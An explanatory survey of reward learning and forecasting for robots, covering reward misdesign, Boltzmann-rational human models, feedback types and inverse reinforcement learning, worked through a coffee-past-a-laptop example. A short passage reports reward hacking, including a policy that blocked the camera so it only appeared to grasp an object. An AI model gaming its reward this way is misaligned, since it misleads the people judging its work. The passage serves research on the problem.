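# Reward learning for robots: inferring what people want and planning ahead with it

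## Why a robot's objective has to be learned, and what forecasting adds

In robotics, reward learning means inferring what people want a robot to do from evidence they provide, such as demonstrations of a task, judgements about which of two attempts was better, physical corrections, or verbal instructions. This produces a rule that assigns numerical scores to behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour that people want more. A robot can use the rule to plan if it can also predict the results of its actions and what the people around it are about to do. Making these predictions is called forecasting.

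The LEAF Lab, a University of Toronto group led by Nick Rhinehart, works on reward learning and forecasting together. Its stated aim is a robot that simulates what would happen under different actions and selects the behaviour that fits what people intend, without a hand-designed reward for every task. In most past work, according to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), engineers either wrote a separate reward by hand for each task or domain or learned one for that task alone. Writing rewards by hand remains common, and *RDA* (2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, Holiday Robotics and Boston Dynamics, describes it as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error.

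### Terms

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the laptop. An *action* is a command at one moment, such as a speed for each joint. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, which in this example is one trip across the table.

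A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number, which is higher the more that situation or action is wanted. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Some methods discount rewards, counting each one for less the later it arrives. Control engineers usually speak of minimising a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). The *value function* gives the expected return from a situation onward under a given policy. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead can use it to estimate the reward after that.

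A *feature* is a measured property of behaviour that the reward may depend on. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has one for this scene, which is zero while the robot's hand is more than 0.3 metres horizontally from the laptop and grows as the hand comes nearer than that. A *reward model* is a learned estimate of the reward function, often a neural network. It is easy to confuse the estimate with the reward function itself, and much of the trouble in this field comes from differences between them. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what the robot will observe after given actions.

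### How hand-written rewards fail

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to get more reward. The reward that matched what they wanted was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. The arm learned nothing from it because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it.

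These rewards changed which behaviour scored highest. In one version, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, the arm flipped the brick over, because the code computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm learned the whole task after further terms for distance were added, so a hand-written reward can work. This one worked for one task in one simulator, after its designers had watched it go wrong and fixed it.

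Knox and colleagues found a more serious mistake in published work on self-driving cars. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Although anyone would prefer the parked car, seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate both returns gave the crash a higher return. This happens whenever the reward for driving halfway, minus the collision penalty, exceeds the reward for staying parked.

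They then asked how rarely a car would have to crash before each reward function ranked driving above staying parked. None of the nine set a stricter standard than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where road safety is beside the point.)

The obvious repair is a larger penalty for crashing. But as Knox and colleagues discuss, a car still learning to drive may then learn to avoid the penalty by never moving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true level as the driving improves. That seems right, but it leaves open what the true level is. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had tuned the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

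Trial and error finds only the faults that somebody notices. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, removed a penalty on waist rotation from the reward of a simulated humanoid because the penalty came from a robot that turns differently. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. The logged figures were still better than those of the corrected policy, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8 per cent of cases against 5.3. When a reward has no term for the waist, the other terms determine how it moves, and if they consistently favour one direction, even slightly, the joint ends up at its limit.

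*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a large language model writes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. Such rewards often beat hand-written ones on benchmarks, but the resulting behaviour can still be poor. On humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reward that ships with the benchmark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the paper's own authors, but movement as odd as hopping backwards is easy to tell from walking.

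One reason to learn the reward is that people often find it easy to say which of two trajectories is better but hard to score trajectories consistently, as Knox and colleagues also note. Someone who could never write a formula for good driving can still reject a trajectory that ends in a crash. People also want different things, so a formula written at the factory cannot capture how a particular owner feels about a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, go further and treat even a hand-written reward as evidence about what its author wanted, to be weighed with other evidence.

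A learned reward can also be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The policy won their approval by placing the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. Reward hacking, in which behaviour scores highly on the reward model but isn't what people wanted, remains a risk whenever a policy is trained on an estimated reward.

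### Copying the demonstrator instead

A robot can also be trained without a reward. In behaviour cloning, engineers record a person performing the task and train a policy to output the action the person took for each observation. The policy does not represent what the person was trying to achieve. The main weakness of behaviour cloning showed up early, in ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of how to get back to it, and a small error could carry the van into situations the network had not been trained on.

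Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the same recordings. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the owner moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a copied motion may pass over it, while a planner with the right reward scores the available paths again and picks another. But copying needs neither a correct reward nor a correct forecast, and it is often the sensible choice for a task that hardly varies. Many vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions, learn mainly by copying.

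### Forecasting outcomes and forecasting people

A planner needs to predict what will happen when the robot acts, such as whether the coffee will spill if the wrist turns at a certain speed, or where the cup will be in two seconds. Both physics simulators and world models can make these predictions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes world models as learning to predict how the environment will evolve from rich sensory data such as images and video.

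Predicting what people will do is different, because people act on aims that a camera can't record. Sometimes a robot may need to know only how people usually behave. The LEAF Lab's navigation system OSCAR learns how long each class of obstacle tends to block a route, and uses this to compute how long to wait before going round. A person will probably move in a few seconds, whereas a parked cart will not. In simulation, after fewer than 20 observations of each class, OSCAR's travel times came within 1 per cent of those of a planner that knew the true waiting times. It did this without modelling why people move. Where habits give little guidance, as at a table laid out in a new way, a robot can predict better if it has some idea of what the person wants. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that inferring people's intent and predicting their behaviour both require a model of how people act given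 what they want. Reward learning therefore helps with forecasting, and vice versa. The two kinds of forecast also interact, because people respond to what the robot does.

In outline, planning with a forecast and a reward runs as follows, with copying underneath for comparison.

> Planning: candidate actions → forecast of what the world and the people will do → reward model scores each predicted trajectory → robot starts on the one with the highest predicted return → new observation → plan again
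>
> Copying: observation → policy trained on demonstrations → action → new observation

Forecasting lets the reward model score a trip before the robot makes it, rather than after the coffee has reached the keyboard. The planner needs those scores to choose among the predicted futures.

### The noisily rational person

To learn from what people do, a robot needs an assumption about how their behaviour relates to what they want. Perfect rationality is too strong, since one slip would then rule out the truth. The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon and colleagues state it as a formula, which in terms of returns reads:

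> P(option) = exp(β × return of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × return) over all the options

So the probability that the person picks an option is proportional to exp(β times its return). The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the person chooses at random, whatever the returns. As β grows, the person picks the best option more often, and in the limit always picks it, or picks evenly among the best options if several tie. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the return, because doubling every return and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers also call this model Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule.

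Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, justifies the exponential with an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their returns, and not on what else is on offer. With three options A, B and C, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The differences in return add while the odds multiply, and the only increasing function that turns sums into products is the exponential. Pitis offers this as a standard for designing artificial agents, so it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming as little as possible about a person beyond the fact that they get, on average, within some margin of the best return. A wider margin means a lower β.

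The assumption about the odds fails when options are similar. *LESS is More* gives a simple example in which two equally good routes lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right that barely differ from the one already there, the formula gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. The predicted chance of going left halves, although nothing about the person has changed.

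### The coffee example

Carrying coffee past a laptop is a standard test in this field. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) opens with a person who demonstrates the task to a robot while concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations, and the robot cannot tell whether it was unimportant to the person or just hard to control. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets a similar task for a seven-jointed Jaco robot arm, and the possible features include the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup.

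The numbers from here on come from a smaller version of the example, in which the arm can take one of three paths. The direct path is 1.0 metre long and keeps the cup above the laptop for 1 second. A detour of 1.6 metres and a long detour of 2.4 metres both avoid the laptop. The robot considers two hypotheses about the owner. A *careful* owner's reward is minus the path length in metres, minus 2 for every second the cup is above the laptop. An *indifferent* owner's reward is minus the path length alone.

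| Path | Length | Time above laptop | Return, careful owner | Return, indifferent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 m | 1 s | −3 | −1 |
| Detour | 1.6 m | 0 s | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Long detour | 2.4 m | 0 s | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The detour is best for the careful owner, and the direct path is best for the indifferent owner. If the robot wrongly assumes its owner is indifferent, it will carry the cup over the laptop and get a return of −3 instead of −1.6, a loss of 1.4. The opposite mistake leads to a needless detour and loses only 0.6. The path lengths and the one second above the laptop are also forecasts. If the arm moved more slowly than predicted and spent 2 seconds there, the direct path's return for the careful owner would be −5.

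The formula gives the probability that each owner would take each of the three paths if they chose in person. At β = 0, every probability would be one third.

| Path | Careful, β = 1 | Careful, β = 5 | Indifferent, β = 1 | Indifferent, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.5% | 0.1% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Detour | 59.0% | 98.1% | 30.6% | 4.7% |
| Long detour | 26.5% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Neither owner has a reason to take the long detour, since the ordinary detour is shorter and avoids the laptop just as well. The careful owner still takes the long detour about a quarter of the time at β = 1, but hardly ever at β = 5.

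## Choosing what the person will give: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or words

To learn a reward, a robot observes what a person did and uses the noisily rational formula to work out which rewards would have made that act likely. How much it learns depends on what it asked the person to do.

### Six kinds of feedback

In a *demonstration*, the person performs the whole task with the robot's body, usually by guiding the arm or working a controller. This is often harder than doing the task with their own body, but it gives the robot a complete example, including where the cup should end up.

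In a *comparison*, the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one. This takes judgement but no skill with the controls. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the person may have to answer many questions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that one well-known experiment on Atari games needed over 5,500 labels per policy.

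A *physical correction* is a push on the moving arm. It takes seconds, but the person must stand within reach of an arm that is safe to touch, and the push mostly concerns whatever was going wrong at that moment. In an *intervention*, the person stops the robot or takes over the controls, so they have to keep watching and react in time. A *success label* is a yes or no after an attempt. Almost anyone can give one, but it leaves open which part of the attempt went wrong. *Language* costs a sentence and can cover situations that have not come up yet, provided the robot can tell which motions fit the words. (People can also use language to say which features matter, which is a different use.)

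The effort of teaching also depends on whether people can see the robot learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In one study, some people gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything, while others taught a robot that learned along the way and asked for examples. The first group repeated themselves, took longer and reported a higher mental workload. The review also found that repeated ratings and comparisons are consistent but inexpressive, while spoken feedback is expressive and efficient.

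### Every act as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat every act of feedback as a choice from a set of alternatives, even when nobody laid the alternatives out. To interpret an act, the robot needs a *choice set*, meaning everything the person could have done instead. It also needs a *grounding*, a rule that translates each alternative into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The formula from the previous section then becomes:

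> P(act) = exp(β × return of the behaviour that the act stands for) ÷ sum of exp(β × return) over the behaviours that all the alternatives stand for

If an act stands for several trajectories, the formula uses their average return. Bayes' rule then updates the robot's beliefs:

> new probability of a reward ∝ old probability × P(act, if that reward were the true one)

The new probabilities are the *posterior*. In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories the person is shown, which gives the Bradley-Terry model used to train many reward models. In a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have demonstrated.

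Suppose the robot in the coffee example starts out thinking its owner equally likely to be careful or indifferent, and assumes β = 1. The table gives its posterior after a single act. For the two rows about stopping, both owners also value a delivered cup at 2 points, since a stopped arm delivers nothing. (Adding 2 to all three paths changes none of the other rows.)

| What the owner does | Alternatives the robot assumes | Probability that the owner is careful |
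|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the detour | All three paths | 66% |
| Picks the detour over the direct path | Those two paths | 69% |
| Says "keep away from the laptop" | That, or "go straight across" | 73% |
| Presses "good" after a detour, having expected the direct path | "Good" or "bad" | 69% |
| Stops the arm halfway along the direct path, just before the laptop | Stopping it or letting it continue | 77% |
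| Lets the arm continue over the laptop | Stopping it or letting it continue | 32% |

The demonstration changes the robot's beliefs less than the comparison does because the demonstration's choice set includes the long detour. Both owners rate that path the same, so including it makes their behaviour look more alike.

A wrong choice set can mislead the robot badly. Say a box blocks the direct path and the robot's camera misses it. The owner demonstrates the detour because it is the shortest path left. The robot assumes all three paths were open, so the probability it assigns to the owner being careful rises to 66 per cent, or to 95 per cent if it assumes β = 5. With the right choice set, that probability would have stayed at 50 per cent, because the two kinds of owner differ only about the direct path.

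For language, the choice set keeps the robot from reading an instruction too literally. An arm that never moves keeps away from the laptop, but a robot that considers what else the owner could have said can infer that an owner who wanted it to stay still would have said so. For praise and criticism, Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so they ground "bad" to the trajectory the person expected. If the owner in the table had expected the detour, "good" would have taught the robot nothing about the laptop.

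The robot combines several acts by multiplying their probabilities, each computed with its own β. The comparison and the sentence in the table together give 86 per cent. Multiplying assumes that the acts are independent once the reward is fixed, which is doubtful if the owner picks the detour partly to be consistent with what they have just said.

### A push, step by step

Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original motion when it ended. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push is evidence about how the robot should do its task. This inference can be described in Jeon and colleagues' terms.

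1. The arm sets off on the direct path, and the owner pushes it sideways, away from the laptop.
2. The robot measures how far the push moved its joints at that moment.
3. It works out what the push implies for the whole path. Moving one point alone would leave a kink, so the robot bends the path smoothly through the new point and keeps the start and end fixed. Here the result is the detour.
4. It does the same for the pushes the owner could have made but didn't. No push stands for the direct path, and a harder push for the long detour.
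5. It applies the formula and Bayes' rule, then plans the rest of the trip with its new beliefs.

The alternatives are the same three paths as in the demonstration, so the posterior is again 66 per cent. Because the ends of the path stay fixed, a push provides no evidence about where the cup should go. The calculation also assumes that the owner meant to push, so the robot will draw the same conclusion if someone bumps the arm by accident.

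### Stopping the robot, and leaving it alone

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice to have it stay where it is for the rest of the time available, and doing nothing as a choice to let it follow its planned trajectory. In the table, the owner's inaction therefore lowers the probability of a careful owner to 32 per cent, because a careful owner would probably have stopped the arm.

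That holds only if the owner was watching. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they were looking elsewhere, the posterior after inaction is 43 per cent instead of 32. The posterior after a stop remains 77 per cent, because a person who stops the arm must have been paying attention. Inaction is common and takes no effort from the person, but it is much weaker evidence than a stop unless the robot has some idea of where the person was looking.

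Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, built a driving system that learns both from an expert's interventions and from the periods without them. While the expert leaves the car alone, their method treats the car's behaviour as good enough. When the expert takes over, it treats the situation just before as bad and the expert's driving as a nearly optimal way to recover. These assumptions become constraints on a learned value function. On a real and a simulated driving task, the system learned collision avoidance from scratch with about one minute of expert control.

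An older method, DAgger, requires the expert to give the right action in every situation the learner visits. Spencer and colleagues' method requires much less of the expert, but "good enough" is a low standard. Someone may let a mediocre trip continue because taking over doesn't seem worth the trouble.

### When people are not noisily rational

All these calculations depend on the noisily rational formula. Psychologists have documented systematic departures from rational choice since the 1970s. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) state that the assumption of rationality is false and that engineers have no ready-made replacement for it. A neural network trained on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted those choices better than any existing psychological theory, but guiding a robot arm is very different from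 choosing a gamble.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such departures matter. Experimenters cannot assign a real person a bias or look up their true reward, so Chan and colleagues simulated people. They started from the standard equation for computing the value of a situation and altered one part at a time. For example, changing how it discounts the future produced short-sighted people, and changing its probabilities produced optimists. They then compared a robot that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy rationality at β = 10.

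The robot that assumed noisy rationality often did very badly, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one small grid world, a person walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to consider a distant one. The robot concludes that the distant reward cannot be worth much more.

When the robot knew the bias, however, biased people could teach it more than rational ones. In a simulated motorway merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching them. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

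Using this requires a good model of the bias, which nobody has for a given owner. A rough model may still help. In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Similar options cause a different problem, which *LESS is More* tested on 80 people recruited online. Among those offered two equally short routes round an obstacle, 47.5 per cent went left. Others saw the same two routes plus two near-copies of the right-hand one. The noisily rational formula predicted that 23 per cent of this second group would go left, but 41 per cent did. The paper's own model gives each trajectory less weight the more others resemble it. Its prediction of 47.5 per cent was closer, but too high.

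This matters for robot arms because their possible paths form a continuum, so many are nearly identical. If the robot in the coffee example listed ten versions of the detour, a demonstration of one of them would raise the probability it assigns to the owner being careful to only 53 per cent. In a further test, 12 people guided an arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. When the robot sampled 100 or fewer alternative paths, its conclusions from a single demonstration depended less on which paths it happened to sample if it used the new model. When it pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary formula was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew these people's true rewards.

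### Estimating how reliable a person is

Many researchers set β to 1 or another fixed value for every type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate it from data. The researchers told a person what reward to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most likely. In simulated grid worlds, they used four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each. The robot then learned new rewards almost as well as if it had known the true β. With β fixed at 1, it did much worse when the simulated person was very noisy.

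Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If the person never errs, the true reward fits the evidence at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person errs, the probability of the error under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. For example, if an indifferent owner takes the detour by mistake, the robot's probability that the owner is careful rises to 66 per cent at β = 1, which further evidence can easily reverse, and to 95 per cent at β = 5.

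Ghosal and colleagues also simulated biased people. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimists. A robot that was given the exact bias often did far better still. The gains from fitting β suggest that some of the damage Chan and colleagues found came from their high fixed β, since a robot with a very low β stays close to its initial beliefs.

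The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most informative at the start and comparisons better for later refinement. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order holds only for fairly reliable people. A very noisy demonstrator may produce almost any trajectory, including many that reveal little, whereas a comparison limits the person to two well-chosen options. A robot that assumes the same β for every type of feedback may keep asking for demonstrations from someone who is bad at them.

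Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world whose slippery controls made demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose what to ask for. The study was tiny and designed to make the two types of feedback differ, but steering a real seven-jointed arm is also harder than answering comparisons. Calibrating β is the harder practical problem, because people must act on a reward that someone else has given them.

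### Learning from several types

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types on a larger scale: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They generated all the feedback by computer in ten simulated environments, mostly walking and driving, and trained policies on the resulting reward models. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two types that used descriptions generally performed best, and they still performed well when Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback.

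The result for descriptions is little help in deciding what to ask a real person. The program simulated a description by grouping similar states and actions and giving each group its average true reward, which few people could do for a robot's joint angles. The more useful finding is that comparisons, the default in much of the field, have no general advantage.

Combining feedback types did not reliably help either. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type for one simulated walker but did no better than the average type for another. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods for combining types needed either advance knowledge of the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory, which is a problem when a person is holding the robot's arm.

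### Late interventions and the moments before a correction

Spencer and colleagues' method treats a short window before each takeover as bad and everything else as good enough. But people often take over late because they are distracted or hope the robot will recover. Late interventions teach the robot how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on prompt interventions and on an equally large set of late ones. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

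The remedy is to ask the expert afterwards how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an already unavoidable crash. If an expert stepped in during one stretch of driving, and an equally or more alert expert let another stretch pass, the first stretch must have been worse. The method learns a cost from many such pairs and trains the policy to avoid costly actions while copying the expert.

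With human experts on a simulated motorway, the resulting policy crashed or had another driving failure in 34 per cent of runs. The failure rate was 85 per cent for copying the interventions alone and 100 per cent for Spencer and colleagues' method. With cruder delay labels, the resulting policy failed in 58 per cent of runs. The gains were smaller on a roundabout (24 per cent, against 36 for copying and 30 for Spencer and colleagues' method) and at an intersection (40 per cent, against 45 and 44).

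*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also replaces fixed labels with comparisons, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Wang and Fitzgerald assume that the behaviour after a correction is better than what the robot had planned, and that the behaviour leading up to it gets slightly worse from moment to moment until the person steps in.

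Comparisons from after the correction were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before it were better for forecasting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 in the tuning runs. Using both worked well for each task, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce how often people have to correct it.

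### Matching feedback to the task, the user and the budget

| Task and user | Ask for | What to budget for | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knows little about the task, and the user can guide it well | Demonstrations | A few complete runs, plus practice with the controls | Estimate β from a practice task, and check which alternatives were really open to the user |
| The user can recognise good behaviour but struggles with the controls | Comparisons | Many short answers, and robot or simulator time to produce the pairs | Make sure the two options differ in something that matters |
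| The robot is nearly right, and its arm is safe to touch | Physical corrections | Seconds per push, with the user within reach | Filter out accidental bumps, and get the goal from another source |
| Someone already supervises the robot and can take over safely | Interventions | Continuous attention, plus a quick grade for lateness | Give inaction little weight unless the user was watching |
| Success is easy to see, and the robot can make many attempts | Success labels | One press per attempt | Fix the standard in advance, so that it does not shift with the user's expectations |
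| The user can state a rule, and the robot can connect it to motions | Language | A sentence, and a check of how the robot understood it | Show the user a planned path before the robot moves |

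## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Almost every method of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, repeats the same four steps:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Work out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
3. Compare this behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the guess to shrink the difference, and go back to step 2.

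Step 2 takes most of the computing time because each new guess at the reward creates a new planning problem. Many rewards usually fit the demonstrations equally well. The methods differ mainly in what they compare at step 3 and how they choose among those rewards.

### Making the demonstrated policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the robot knows the person's whole policy and the person never makes a mistake. A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would lead somewhere better. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition this puts on the reward:

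> (P_shown − P_other) × (I − γ P_shown)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0, for every other action

R lists the reward of each state. P_shown holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the person's actions, and P_other holds those probabilities for an alternative action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state if the person keeps acting as shown. The inequality therefore requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative would lead to.

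Every term is linear in R, so a linear programme can search for a solution. However, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward that puts the largest gap between the person's action and the next best one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two additions, a cap on each reward to stop the gap growing for ever and a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. These rules select one reward, but the person's behaviour provides no evidence for the rules themselves.

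### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can perform as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature with later amounts discounted. If the robot in the coffee example matches its owner's average path length and average time above the laptop, it earns the same return as its owner whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, the returns differ by at most the distance between the two lists of feature expectations, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

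The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the person scores higher than every policy on the list by the widest margin, solves for the best policy under those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance ε. An engineer can then pick a policy from the list, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each trip. If the owner takes the direct path on one trip in five, the robot matches the owner's average features by also taking it on one trip in five.

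With k features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k ÷ ((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. To come within ε of the person's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe this many demonstrations:

> 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k ÷ δ)

For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,000 demonstrations. This is the worst case, and far fewer were enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car five driving styles from two minutes of driving each. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations for all five styles, although a person chose each policy by inspection.

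The weights were less trustworthy. One demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting those in the way. The reward behind the chosen policy gave collisions a small positive weight, although the demonstrator had not been trying to hit anyone. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights. It guarantees performance only in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover replanning after the laptop has moved, which is the usual reason for wanting a reward.

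### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can match the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the maximum entropy probability distribution over paths, which matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When each action's outcome is certain, this distribution is the noisily rational formula with β absorbed into the weights.

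The robot then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For each feature, the slope it follows is a simple difference:

> slope = average amount in the demonstrations − average amount the current reward predicts

In the coffee example, suppose the robot knows that the penalty for each metre is 1 and has to learn the penalty for each second above the laptop. If the slope is negative, the robot should raise the laptop penalty.

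| Penalty per second | Predicted seconds above the laptop | Slope if every demonstration is a detour | Slope if one in five is direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

If one demonstration in five is direct, the fitted penalty is about 1.6. If they are all detours, it grows without limit, because any finite penalty leaves direct trips some probability and a larger one always fits slightly better. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser that keeps the weights small. A few demonstrations that are all detours therefore show that the owner cares about the laptop, but the size of the penalty depends largely on the optimiser's settings.

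The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible on a real map. The algorithm instead works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each state.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route covered at least 90 per cent of the real one 53 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for simply predicting the fastest route and 51 per cent for the best rival method. So most of the gain came from learning a reward at all, and rather little from maximum entropy. (The same mathematics can forecast where a pedestrian is heading.)

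A rival to maximum entropy assigns probabilities to actions one junction at a time. Suppose three routes to the goal are equally good, but two of them share a road before they fork. The rival gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect. *LESS is More* found that people tend to treat near-copies of a route more like a single option, so whether the split is a defect depends on how different the two branches are.

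Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that applying the exponential formula directly when outcomes depend on chance makes the modelled person far too optimistic. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise to one worth 0. Its expected value is 0.1, but the direct formula takes the logarithm of the average exponential and gives 5.4. A robot using this formula would interpret an ordinary cautious choice as evidence of strange preferences. Most current methods avoid this by averaging over chance in the ordinary way and applying the exponential only to the person's own choices, an approach called maximum causal entropy.

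### Bayesian inference and the second detour

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over all the candidate rewards instead of choosing a single best one. The prior, meaning the robot's initial beliefs, can encode an assumption such as "most states have no reward". The probability of each demonstrated action is proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α plays the same role as β.

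In the coffee example at β = 1, one demonstrated detour raised the probability that the owner is careful from 50 to 66 per cent. The detour multiplied the odds by the ratio of the two owners' chances of taking it, 0.59 ÷ 0.31, or about 1.93. A second detour would multiply the odds by 1.93 again.

| Demonstrations | Probability that the owner is careful |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One detour | 66% |
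| Two detours | 79% |
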